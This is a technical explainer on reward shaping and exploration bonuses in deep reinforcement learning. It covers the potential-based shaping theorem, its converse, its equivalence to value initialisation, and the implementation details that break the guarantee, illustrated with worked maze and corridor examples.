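# Reward shaping and exploration bonuses in deep reinforcement learning, and when they work against the task

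## Rewards, returns and the terms added to them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent acts on an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot or a set of mathematics problems, and after each action it receives a number, the reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the agent's actions, and training adjusts the network to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.

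The task reward defines the task and later measures how well the agent does it. Task rewards often give too little feedback to learn from, so the designer adds a second reward during training for getting nearer to the goal, reaching unfamiliar situations, or acting unpredictably. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) writes the training reward as R + F, where R is the task reward and F is the added reward, and uses R alone for evaluation. The added reward often speeds up learning, but it can also produce an agent that is very good at collecting F and does the task poorly.

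### A small maze

Most of the ideas fit in a maze of five cells and an exit.

```
A – B – C – D – exit
    |
    X
```

Each episode begins with the agent in cell A and ends when it reaches the exit. Cell X is a dead end. The agent's state is the cell it occupies. At each time step it takes one of four actions (north, south, east, west), and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. The task reward is +1 for the move that reaches the exit and 0 for every other move.

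A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, each shrunk according to how late it comes:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, walking straight out takes four moves and earns $0.9^3 = 0.729$, while a detour through X takes six and earns $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. Without discounting, both would earn 1. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, includes an exercise in which a robot gets +1 for escaping a maze, with no discount, and never gets better at escaping. This is probably because a slow escape scores as well as a fast one. Discounting would fix that, and so would a reward of −1 for every step spent inside.

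The value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. If the agent always takes the shortest way out, D is worth 1, C 0.9, B 0.81, and A and X 0.729 each. An action value is the expected return from taking a given action now and following the policy afterwards. In B, going east is worth 0.81 and going south into X only 0.656, because the agent then has to come back. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state.

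### How deep agents learn

Real tasks have too many states to list their values in a table, so neural networks estimate the values instead. Value-based methods train a network to predict action values by moving each prediction towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest predicted value.

Policy-gradient methods train the policy directly. The agent acts for a while, and an update then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the rest. The usual estimate of the direction in which to change the network's parameters is an average over the $N$ time steps in the batch:

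$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} A_t \, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability of the action taken, $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the parameters, and the advantage $A_t$ estimates how much better that action was than the policy's average in that state. Actor-critic methods estimate the advantage using a second network, the critic, which learns to predict returns. The policy is called the actor.

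Two actor-critic algorithms appear often. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, makes several small updates from each new batch of experience and removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, typically 20 per cent. This cap affects only the incentive and, according to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), is not a hard limit on how far the policy moves. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) described in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, reuses old experience, so it needs less data, and trains the actor to maximise both reward and randomness.

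### Why a reward at the goal is hard to learn from

An untrained agent that picks each direction with probability 1/4 needs 52 moves on average to get out of the maze, which is tolerable. In a plain corridor, however, the average grows roughly with the square of the length and reaches about 20,000 moves at 100 cells. Every reward is 0 until the first success, so the agent has no basis for preferring one action to another. Random play does much worse in tasks where one mistake ends the episode. If an agent has to get 20 moves in a row right, with four choices each time, it succeeds about once in a trillion attempts.

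Researchers describe such a reward as sparse, though *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) observes that only a handful of the papers that identify sparsity as a problem define it. Delay is a separate problem. The +1 comes after a long series of moves, and the agent has to work out which ones mattered.

The exploration–exploitation dilemma underlies both. Suppose X gave a reward of 0.1 and also ended the episode. An agent that found X first and then always repeated the best thing it knew would earn a return of 0.09 per episode and never discover that the exit was worth 0.729. An agent that kept acting at random would discover the exit but make little use of it. Doing well requires both exploring and exploiting, and the right balance depends on facts about the environment that the agent has not yet learned.

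The simplest way to make an agent explore is to have it take a random action every so often. This achieves little in a long corridor, because random steps mostly cancel each other out. An exploration bonus adds a reward for exploring, so that an agent that only maximises return will explore to earn it.

### Three kinds of added term

Progress shaping rewards the agent for signs of progress that the designer has chosen in advance. In the maze, the designer might give a reward of 1 for every move that brings the agent a cell nearer to the exit. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* advises against rewarding subgoals. In its chess example, an agent rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them but lose the game. The chapter recommends putting hints about how to do the task into the agent's initial policy or initial value estimates instead, where later experience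 can override them.

A novelty bonus is larger for states that the agent has seen less often or predicts less well. The simplest version counts visits to each cell and gives, for example, 1 for the first visit, 1/2 for the second and 1/3 for the third. At the start, visiting X earns the same bonus as visiting any other cell, although X leads nowhere. The bonus is attractive because the designer does not need to know where the exit is. Counters help little when an agent rarely sees exactly the same state twice, as with camera images. Many deep agents instead use a network's prediction error to measure novelty. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes these bonuses from episodic ones, which reward states that are new within the current episode. Papers often call exploration bonuses "intrinsic" and the task reward "extrinsic".

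An entropy bonus rewards the agent for spreading probability across its actions. Policy entropy is 0 when the agent is certain to go east and reaches its maximum, about 1.39 for four actions, when all directions are equally likely. In the maze, the bonus keeps the agent from settling on "always south" after a few unlucky episodes. Unlike a novelty bonus, it doesn't depend on where the agent has been.

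All of these fit one form:

$$\text{training reward} = \text{task reward} + \text{weight} \times \text{added term}$$

Work on novelty mostly uses $\beta$ for the weight, while Haarnoja and colleagues use $\alpha$ for the entropy weight, which they call the temperature. PPO fits the form only loosely because its entropy bonus is added to the objective for each update, not to the return. The agent therefore gains nothing by heading for states where it could act more randomly later. A SAC agent does gain from reaching such states, because future entropy counts towards its return just as future reward does.

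Designers usually fix the weight on the added term by hand, according to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), even though it can strongly affect learning and the right balance may differ between tasks and between stages of training. The right weight also depends on the scale of the task rewards. Multiplying them all by ten does not change the best policy for the task alone, but it cuts the added term's relative influence to a tenth unless the designer rescales the weight to match.

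### Two returns and two questions

With an added term, every policy has two returns. Its true return is the discounted sum of task rewards. Its shaped return is the discounted sum of training rewards, which the agent tries to increase. The progress term from the maze, which adds 1 for each move nearer to the exit and subtracts nothing for moving away, shows how much the two returns can differ. The table compares three policies from A, with $\gamma = 0.9$.

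| Policy | True return | Shaped return, weight 0.1 | Shaped return, weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the exit | 0.73 | 1.07 | 2.45 |
| Dawdle: step east with probability 1/4, otherwise push against the north wall | 0.26 | 0.45 | 1.22 |
| Walk to D, then pace between C and D for ever | 0 | 0.62 | 3.08 |

At weight 0.5, the pacing agent earns a higher return than the one that leaves, because it collects the progress reward on every second move, though it never does the task. Pacing starts to earn more than leaving at a weight of about 0.27. Bahrpeyma recounts a similar result from a 1998 experiment with a simulated bicycle, in which the agent rode in circles, collecting progress reward, instead of going to its goal.

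Whether an added term changes which policy is best depends on the rewards and the environment, and in a small enough case it can be worked out by hand. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy in a task that never ends, since every state's value goes up by the same amount. In the maze, however, rewards stop at the exit, so a bonus of more than 1/9 per step makes it best never to leave. Potential-based shaping, which adds the discounted change in a number assigned to each state, is the best-known way to add a term without changing the best policy. Exploration bonuses do not in general have this guarantee. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) classes them as reward shaping but notes that they need not have the potential-based form and so may change the optimal policy.

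The added term can also affect how the agent learns, including which states it visits, how soon it reaches the task reward and where it gets stuck. These effects depend on the algorithm, the network and the training budget, and researchers can usually determine them only by experiment. A term that leaves the optimal policy unchanged may still slow learning. Conversely, a novelty bonus that changes the optimal policy early in training may do no lasting harm if it fades after leading the agent to the task reward.

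Experiments do not always separate the two effects. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data* (2025) tested three novelty bonuses, all based on the errors of learned networks, in an environment where the task reward was already frequent, and found that they could hinder learning. This is a reason not to add bonuses by default, but poor learning curves do not show why the bonus hindered learning. It may have made a different policy best, or it may only have made the agent explore unnecessarily when the task reward was enough to guide it.

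The path matters because agents improve in steps, from one mediocre policy to a slightly better one, and the shaped return drives each step. Shaping is *non-monotone* when the shaped return can rise while the true return falls. The table has an example even at weight 0.1, where walking straight out is still the best policy on both scores. When a dawdling agent switches to pacing, its shaped return rises from 0.45 to 0.62, while its true return falls from 0.26 to 0. Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged can therefore still rank the other policies in the wrong order.

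Some papers on shaping use "monotone" in an unrelated sense, to describe a potential whose values only grow during training. Such a potential can exist whether or not the true return rises with the shaped return.

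## Shaping with a potential and why it leaves the best policy unchanged

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and drive it to a distant goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. It learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it received reward for the half or so of each lap spent approaching the goal and no penalty for the rest. The learning algorithm had worked properly, since circling was a good policy for the reward they had set.

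Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of squares with the goal at one end. Every move earns −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. Suppose the designer adds 3 to every move towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back still earns −1, so each round trip earns 1, and an agent that moves back and forth forever collects more than any finite reward at the goal. The designer can fix this by also subtracting 3 from every move away from the goal. A round trip then earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as before the designer added anything. This is equivalent to numbering the squares 0, 3, 6 and 9 towards the goal and rewarding the agent with the change in number each time it moves.

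### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this cure into a general rule. They worked with Markov decision processes, the standard model of a reinforcement learning task, in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which assigns a number to every state. When action $a$ takes the agent from state $s$ to state $s'$, the shaping term is

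$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the task's own discount factor. Their theorem is that the task reward R and the training reward R + F have exactly the same optimal policies. The potential can be any function of the state, including a badly misleading one. In a task that never ends, γ must be below 1 and the potential must stay within some finite bounds. In a task that does end, it is enough to set the potential of every terminal state to zero. The potential must also stay fixed during training, unless the designer handles the changes with some care.

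The proof takes a few lines. Follow the agent through states $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on, and add up the discounted shaping terms for the first $T$ moves:

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent gains $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ on arriving in $s_1$ and loses $\Phi(s_1)$ on leaving it. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and cancels the gain. Without the $\gamma$ in the shaping formula, the two terms would not match. The terms for every other intermediate state cancel in the same way, so the sum telescopes. The last term, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, goes to zero as $T$ grows. If the episode ends instead, this term is zero because the terminal state has zero potential. In both cases, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains.

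The agent has no influence over where it starts, so this leftover is the same whatever it does. For every policy π,

$$V'_\pi(s_0) = V_\pi(s_0) - \Phi(s_0)$$

where $V$ is the expected true return and $V'$ the expected shaped return. If episodes can start in several places, the offset is the average potential of those places, which the policy doesn't affect either. Action values, which the literature usually calls Q-values, shift in the same way. Writing $Q^*$ for the action values of an optimal policy, the shaped task has

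$$Q'^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Shaping with a potential Φ subtracts the same amount, Φ(s), from the optimal value of every action in state s, so the best action stays the best. Klassen presents a direct proof that starts from the Bellman equation, which defines $Q^*(s,a)$ as the expected reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives the Bellman equation of the shaped task, whose solution is $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$.

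This works only if the offset depends on the state alone. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, describe an extension in which the potential also depends on the action, so that a designer can recommend particular actions. The learned values of different actions are then reduced by different amounts, so an agent that picks the action with the highest learned value may pick the wrong one. It has to add Φ(s,a) back to each learned value before choosing.

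### More than the best policy

The proof implies a stronger result than the theorem states. Potential-based shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so it preserves the ranking of all policies and the gaps between their returns. A policy that collects 0.3 more true return than another also collects 0.3 more shaped return. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal, which matters because deep agents rarely find the exact optimum.

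It also means that shaped and true return always rise and fall together when the potential is fixed, so the shaping is monotone. No fixed potential could have given the dawdling agent in the maze a higher shaped return for switching to pacing.

The converse also holds. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that if a change to the reward, for each state, shifts the return of all trajectories starting there by the same amount, the change must be potential shaping. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) compare the potential to height in a gravitational field, where the energy needed to carry a load up a hill depends on the heights of the two ends and not on the path between them.

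Their analogy leads to a simple test for a proposed shaping term. If two routes of two moves each start in the same state and end in the same state, but their total discounted shaping differs, the term is not potential-based.

### A corridor with numbers

For example, an agent might be in a corridor with squares numbered 0 to 3 and a goal just beyond square 3. It can step forward, step back, or push against the side wall and stay put. Reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the episode, every other move earns 0, and γ = 0.9. To encourage progress, a designer might add 1 for every forward step or use each square's number as its potential Φ, with Φ = 0 at the goal. The table shows the returns of an agent that starts on square 2.

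| Behaviour from square 2 | True return | With +1 per forward step | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk through 3 to the goal | 0.9 | 2.8 | −1.1 |
| Step forward and back for ever | 0 | 5.3 | −2 |
| Push against the wall for ever | 0 | 0 | −2 |

With the naive bonus, the looping agent gets 1 on every second move, for a discounted total of 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.3, which is nearly twice what the agent that finishes gets in bonuses.

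Under the potential, stepping from 2 to 3 still earns a positive shaping term, 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7. Stepping back gives 0.9 × 2 − 3 = −1.2. One round trip gives 0.7 − 0.9 × 1.2 = −0.38, and repeating it forever brings the total to −2. Walking to the goal gives 0.7 for the first step and 0 − 3 = −3 for the second, for a total of 0.7 − 0.9 × 3 = −2. Pushing against the wall gives −0.2 each time, which also adds up to −2. The shaping total for all three behaviours is minus the potential of the starting square, so only the task reward separates them.

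The naive bonus fails the two-route test. From square 2, going forward and then back earns 1, while going back and then forward earns 0.9, because the same bonus arrives one move later. With the potential, both routes earn −0.38.

Wiewiora describes the guarantee as meaning that no cycle through a sequence of states gives a net benefit from the shaping. Bahrpeyma notes that moves within a cycle can earn positive shaping rewards, but an agent cannot raise its total by repeating the cycle. With discounting, even a complete cycle can earn a positive shaping reward. Suppose the designer had set each square's potential to minus the number of moves left to the goal, so that square 2 had a potential of −2 and square 3 a potential of −1. A round trip from square 2 would then earn +0.38, and looping for ever would earn +2. But walking to the goal would also earn +2 in shaping, plus the task reward.

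### Why no other form is safe everywhere

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that no other way of changing the reward is sure to keep the best policy when the designer knows nothing more about the task. (They set aside multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, which is always harmless.) For every additive term that is not potential-based, there is at least one environment and task reward in which the term makes a wrong policy best. The result does not imply that such a term does harm in every environment, or even in most.

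Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, adapt the original proof, which builds a trap for any given term F. The trap needs three states. State $s_3$ is a final resting place that the agent never leaves, and F pays nothing there. (If F did pay a constant amount there, one could subtract that amount from F everywhere, which changes no policy's rank in a task that never ends.) From $s_1$ the agent can go to $s_3$ directly or by way of $s_2$. Let Δ be the extra shaping that the detour collects:

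$$\Delta = F(s_1,s_2) + \gamma F(s_2,s_3) - F(s_1,s_3)$$

If Δ were zero for every choice of $s_1$ and $s_2$, then F would be potential-based, with Φ(s) = −F(s, s₃). So if F is not potential-based, Δ is nonzero for some pair of states. The last step is to give the direct move a task reward of Δ/2 and every other move a task reward of 0. If Δ is positive, the direct move earns Δ/2 more task reward than the detour, but the detour earns Δ more in shaping, so its total reward in training is higher by Δ/2. If Δ is negative, the detour is better for the task, but the direct move has the higher total reward in training.

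The naive corridor bonus has this problem. Suppose a shortcut leads from square 2 straight to the goal, and the designer pays 1 for any forward move, however long. The shortcut earns 1 in shaping and the walk through square 3 earns 1.9, so Δ is 0.9. If the shortcut has a task reward of 0.45 and the walk has none, the shaped returns are 1.45 and 1.9, so the agent takes the walk and earns no task reward.

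Lu and colleagues proved both halves of the theorem for games with several players. In these games, potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the sets of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy.

### What the converse leaves open

A term without the potential-based form can still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular environment, as the maze's progress reward did at a weight of 0.1. A designer can check this if they know enough about the environment and it is small enough to solve.

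Knowing only a little about the dynamics does not help much, however. Jenner and colleagues considered a designer who knows that certain moves are impossible but nothing else about the dynamics. For example, the designer might know that an agent on a grid cannot jump between distant squares, but not where the walls are or how likely a move is to fail. Ng and colleagues' original proof does not cover this case, because it allows for environments in which any state can lead to any other. Jenner and colleagues proved that potential shaping is still the only additive term that is safe in every environment fitting such a description, whatever the task reward. Their proof requires that wherever two different next states are possible, separate actions could lead to them.

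At the other extreme, the designer knows the environment completely. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out every change to the reward that keeps the set of optimal policies in one known environment. The recipe is to choose any number Ψ(s) for each state, to serve as its new optimal value. The new reward $R_2$ must then satisfy

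$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\Psi(s')\big] \le \Psi(s)$$

with equality for the actions that were already optimal and strict inequality for all the others. The expectation is over the possible next states. This leaves enormous freedom, because the penalty for each inferior action can be as large or as small as the designer likes. But using the recipe requires knowing which actions are optimal, and a designer who knew that would have no need to train an agent.

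Preserving the order of all policies allows far fewer changes to the reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) gives the exact condition for a known environment. Two reward functions rank all policies alike if and only if some combination of potential shaping, multiplication by a positive constant, and S′-redistribution turns one into the other. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected reward. For example, if a step on a slippery floor is equally likely to end on either of two squares, the designer can add 1 to the reward for landing on one and subtract 1 from the reward for landing on the other.

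For a deep agent, the stricter condition is often the relevant one. Skalse and colleagues point out that practical algorithms may not find a global optimum, so it may be prudent to preserve the whole order of policies. A guarantee about the best policy does not help an agent that stops improving partway up the ranking, like the one that paces in the maze.

The converse also applies only to terms that depend on the current state, the action and the next state. Researchers have built other safe terms from potentials that depend on the agent's history.

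### The potential as a starting guess

A potential-based shaping term can speed up learning even though it drops out of every comparison between policies. Wiewiora (2003) explained why in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. For a large class of agents, adding the term has exactly the same effect as starting with different value estimates.

The proof concerns Q-learning, a value-based method that in its simplest form keeps a table with one estimate Q(s,a) for each state and action. After each move, which yields reward $r$, the agent corrects the entry by a fraction η of its error:

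$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Take two learners. One starts with a table $Q_0$ and receives the shaping term on every move. The other starts with $Q_0(s,a) + \Phi(s)$ and receives only the task reward. Suppose that at some point their tables still differ by exactly Φ(s), as they do at the start, and that both learn from the same move. The unshaped learner's error is then

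$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}\big(Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\big) - Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

Taking Φ(s′) out of the maximum leaves $r + F(s,a,s') + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$, which is the shaped learner's error. So both tables change by the same amount and always differ by Φ(s). In the corridor, a shaped learner that starts from zero has an error of 0.7 when it first steps from square 2 to square 3. An unshaped learner that starts with values of 2 and 3 for those squares has an error of 0.9 × 3 − 2, which is also 0.7.

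The learners also have to choose actions in the same way. They do if the choice depends only on the differences between action values in a state, because adding Φ(s) to every value leaves those differences unchanged. Wiewiora calls such policies advantage-based. They include the greedy rule, which always takes the highest-valued action, the ε-greedy rule, which does the same except for an occasional random move, and the Boltzmann rule, which chooses actions with probabilities that grow exponentially with their values. A rule that depended on the absolute size of the values, such as exploring only when every value was below some threshold, would treat the two learners differently.

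Wiewiora extends the result to Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, and to other methods that learn from the same kind of error. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that it holds for arbitrary learning rules or for neural networks. Each correction changes only one entry in a table, but in a network it also changes the estimates for many other states, so the difference between the two learners' estimates is not guaranteed to stay constant.

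Within these limits, a potential is a first guess at how good each state is. It influences what the agent tries early on, and experience gradually corrects it. For an agent that stores its values in a table, potential-based shaping is therefore equivalent to following Sutton and Barto's advice to put hints into the initial value estimates instead of the reward. Wiewiora concludes that such an agent does not need shaping rewards, since the designer can initialize the table with the potential. Shaping may still be useful in continuous state spaces, because the designer can choose a potential that the agent's representation of values could not express.

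### Good guesses and bad ones

The natural choice of potential is V*, the value function of an optimal policy. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (Zou, Ren and colleagues, 2019) showed that the expected training reward of an action then becomes $Q^*(s,a) - \max_{a'}Q^*(s,a')$, which is zero for the best actions and negative for all others. The agent can therefore recognise a mistake from the next reward. In the maze, going east from B would earn 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0, and going south into the dead end would earn 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 ≈ −0.15.

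Designers don't know V* before solving the task, so they have to approximate it. Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues did this in a grid world where the agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite one. Each step gave a reward of -1, and a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. They estimated that a step towards the goal would make about 0.8 squares of progress, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. They also tried half that potential. In a harder version, the agent had to pick up numbered flags in order, and the potential depended on how many it had collected. Klassen concludes that thinking about potentials can help designers find useful shaping rewards.

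Even a perfect potential can fail to help if the values in the agent's table start out wrong. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) used V* as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid and varied only the starting value, which was the same for every table entry. With a starting value of 1 or −1, the agent had not converged after 100,000 training steps. With 0, it converged quickly but took much longer to become stable, because it could not tell a good action it had already found from one it had never tried. Moving the starting value from 0 by 0.01 in the pessimistic direction fixed this.

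Wiewiora's equivalence helps to explain these results. The agent's initial value estimates are the potential plus the values already in the table, so an agent with V* as its potential and −1 in every entry starts from V* − 1. Its estimates for untried actions are then too low, and the first action it tries seems good by comparison, even if it is a poor one. With +1 in every entry, each action turns out worse than estimated, so the agent has to try them all, possibly several times. Starting too low is generally more harmful than starting too high. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that when starting values are too low, the time needed to find a goal for the first time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Optimistic values keep this growth polynomial if the environment is deterministic.

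According to Müller and Kudenko, if every entry in the table starts at $Q_{\text{init}}$, the first visit to an action raises its estimate when the training reward exceeds $(1-\gamma)Q_{\text{init}}$ and lowers it when the reward is smaller. If the table starts at zero, a move that the designer wants the agent to repeat should therefore earn a positive training reward.

The corridor potential fails this test at the step into the goal. Moving from square 3 to the goal earns 1 from the task and −3 from the shaping term, −2 in all, while pushing against the wall on square 3 earns −0.3. An agent that starts with a table of zeros will at first prefer the wall, and will learn that the goal is better only after the small losses have added up. The best policy has not changed, but the potential has made it harder to learn. Müller and Kudenko derived bounds that prevent this. If reaching the goal earns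 1, other moves earn 0 and the table starts at zero, the potential should stay between 0 and 1. Multiplying the corridor potential by 0.2 satisfies the upper bound. Forward steps then earn between 0.14 and 0.18, the final step earns 0.4, and staying put or stepping back never earns more than 0.

In a long corridor, the original potential also stops rewarding progress. Stepping from square 9 to square 10 earns 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, and every forward step after that earns a negative term. Scaling the potential doesn't help, since it changes the size of these terms but not their sign. Because of discounting, the potential has to grow by more than about 11 per cent in one move for the shaping term to be positive. Müller and Kudenko show that any continuous potential gives some moves the wrong sign. Small improvements earn a negative term if the potential is positive, and small setbacks can earn a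 positive term if it is negative.

Their own remedy for a mismatch with the starting values is to add a constant to the potential of every state except the terminal ones. This raises or lowers the reward for every ordinary move by the same amount without changing the designer's preferences between states. The remedy is meant particularly for deep networks, whose initial outputs are hard to set directly. However, the terminal potential has to stay at zero, so a large constant can make every move that ends an episode look attractive to an inexperienced agent, or make all of them look bad, including those that reach the goal.

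## Where the potential-based guarantee breaks in deep reinforcement learning

The theorem of Ng and colleagues applies when the potential stays fixed, depends only on the state and is zero wherever an episode ends. Its guarantee is for the discounted return, which most training software does not plot. Deep agents often violate these conditions, usually unintentionally, through an implementation detail. Even an agent that meets all of them may learn no faster than one without shaping.

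### Potentials at the end of an episode

When an episode ends after $T$ moves, the discounted shaping terms sum to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. The second term is fixed, but the agent influences the first through where and when the episode ends, so the terminal potential has to be zero.

Bahrpeyma credits Grześ (2017) with showing that a nonzero terminal potential changes the solution an agent converges to. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent is one move away from two exits. The correct exit has a task reward of 1 and a potential of 0, while the other has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 2. With shaping, the correct exit earns 1 and the other earns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, both minus the potential of the current state, so the best policy in training takes the wrong exit. Bahrpeyma adds that when a network learns the potential, programmers have to set it to zero at terminal states explicitly, because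 training won't necessarily do so.

Giving every exit the same nonzero potential doesn't solve the problem, because $\gamma^T$ still depends on how long the agent takes. A constant bonus on every move has this problem too, because adding $b$ to each move's reward is the same as giving every state, including the exit, a potential of $b/(\gamma-1)$. In the five-cell maze, a bonus of 1/9 corresponds to a potential of −1.11. The exit's discounted potential then cancels the reward for leaving (1 − 0.9 × 1.11 = 0), which is why a larger bonus makes it best never to leave. If the designer sets the exit's potential to zero, the final move earns an extra 1.11, which equals the value of the future bonuses the agent gives up by leaving. Müller and Kudenko make this point against Sun and colleagues (2022), who treated a constant shift of the reward as a way to make an agent's starting values more optimistic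 or pessimistic. The shift does have that effect, but in tasks that end it can also change the best policy.

Time limits cause a subtler problem. Müller and Kudenko count the last state before a time limit as terminal, so its potential must also be zero. In one of their grid experiments, each move earned −1 and they had shifted the other potentials by about −20. An agent cut off by the time limit therefore received a shaping reward of nearly 20, and in some runs it got stuck returning to the square where an earlier episode had timed out. The shaping rewards still summed correctly over the whole episode, but the agent could see only its position, not the time remaining, so it probably credited the reward to the square.

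### Potentials that change during training

Many useful potentials change as the agent learns, for example because they come from a network that is still training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) showed how to keep the guarantee in this case. If $\Phi_k$ is the potential in force at step $k$, the shaping term for the next move is

$$F_k = \gamma\,\Phi_{k+1}(s') - \Phi_k(s)$$

The agent gains $\gamma\Phi_{k+1}(s')$ on arriving in $s'$ and loses $\Phi_{k+1}(s')$ on leaving it, so the terms cancel as before. They would not cancel if the programmer used $\Phi_k$ for both states. For example, a novelty-based potential might fall from 1 to 0.5 around the time the agent arrives in a state. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent would gain 0.9 on arrival and lose 0.5 on departure, worth 0.45 after discounting, for a net gain of 0.45.

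This pairing is easy to break in agents that learn from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions that they sample repeatedly. The potential may have changed by the time the agent samples a transition. In the four-square corridor with γ = 0.9, suppose squares 2 and 3 had potentials of 2 and 3 when the agent visited them, and that both potentials have since doubled. The table shows the shaping rewards the agent would learn from under three ways of handling this change.

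| Shaping reward in the buffer | Step from 2 to 3 | Step from 3 to 2 | Round trip from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original reward | 0.7 | −1.2 | −0.38 |
| Recompute both potentials | 1.4 | −2.4 | −0.76 |
| Recompute only the potential on arrival | 3.4 | 0.6 | 3.94 |

Recomputing only one of the two lets the agent gain reward from both steps, so it has a reason to pace back and forth, which potentials are supposed to prevent.

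The other two options are sound but have drawbacks. Bahrpeyma notes that keeping the original rewards preserves the pairing, but each training batch then mixes rewards from many versions of the potential. Recomputing both gives ordinary potential-based shaping under the current potential, but the agent faces a new shaped task after every update. In either case, the critic's target keeps changing. Bahrpeyma suggests updating the potential only occasionally and emptying the buffer when it changes, though this discards data, and found no controlled study of which option works best. PPO avoids the buffer problem because it learns only from recent experience, but its critic still has to adapt when the potential changes.

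A changing potential also leaves old value estimates out of date. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the state's current potential, so a fixed potential never affects their order. But if the agent last updated one action's estimate when the potential was 1 and another's when it was 3, the second estimate is too low by 2 relative to the first until the agent tries that action again. Müller and Kudenko note that Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and starting values fails when the potential changes. Bahrpeyma cautions that if the potential depends on the agent's network weights, the guarantee applies to a larger process whose state includes those weights, and invariance in the original task does not automatically follow.

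Reward clipping can also break the guarantee. Many agents for Atari video games limit each reward to between −1 and 1. If the programmer clips after adding the shaping term, an agent could earn +1 for each of three steps up, then fall back to the start in a single move that earns −1 instead of −3.

### Arbitrary advice and a mistaken proof

Advice can be hard to express as a potential. A designer may know that moving right is usually good in a grid without knowing how good each square is. Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to convert any such advice into a potential automatically and claimed that the conversion left the best policy unchanged. Behboudian and colleagues later found an error in the proof.

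The method learns a potential Φ(s,a) for state–action pairs, alongside the agent's ordinary values. It treats the negative of the advice as a reward and learns the corresponding value function, so that once learning has settled,

$$\Phi(s,a) = -R_{\text{advice}}(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s',a')\big]$$

Rearranging this shows that the shaping term $\gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$ equals the advice reward on average, as intended. But the claim could not be right, because an agent that simply maximises its shaped values is maximising task reward plus arbitrary advice, which can favour a different policy.

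When the potential depends on the action, the agent has to add it back to its learned values before choosing an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the agent should add back the initial potential $\Phi_0$, so no correction would be needed if it started at zero. Behboudian and colleagues showed that the agent has to add back the current potential $\Phi_t$ instead. The original formula is correct only for the first state and action that the agent visits.

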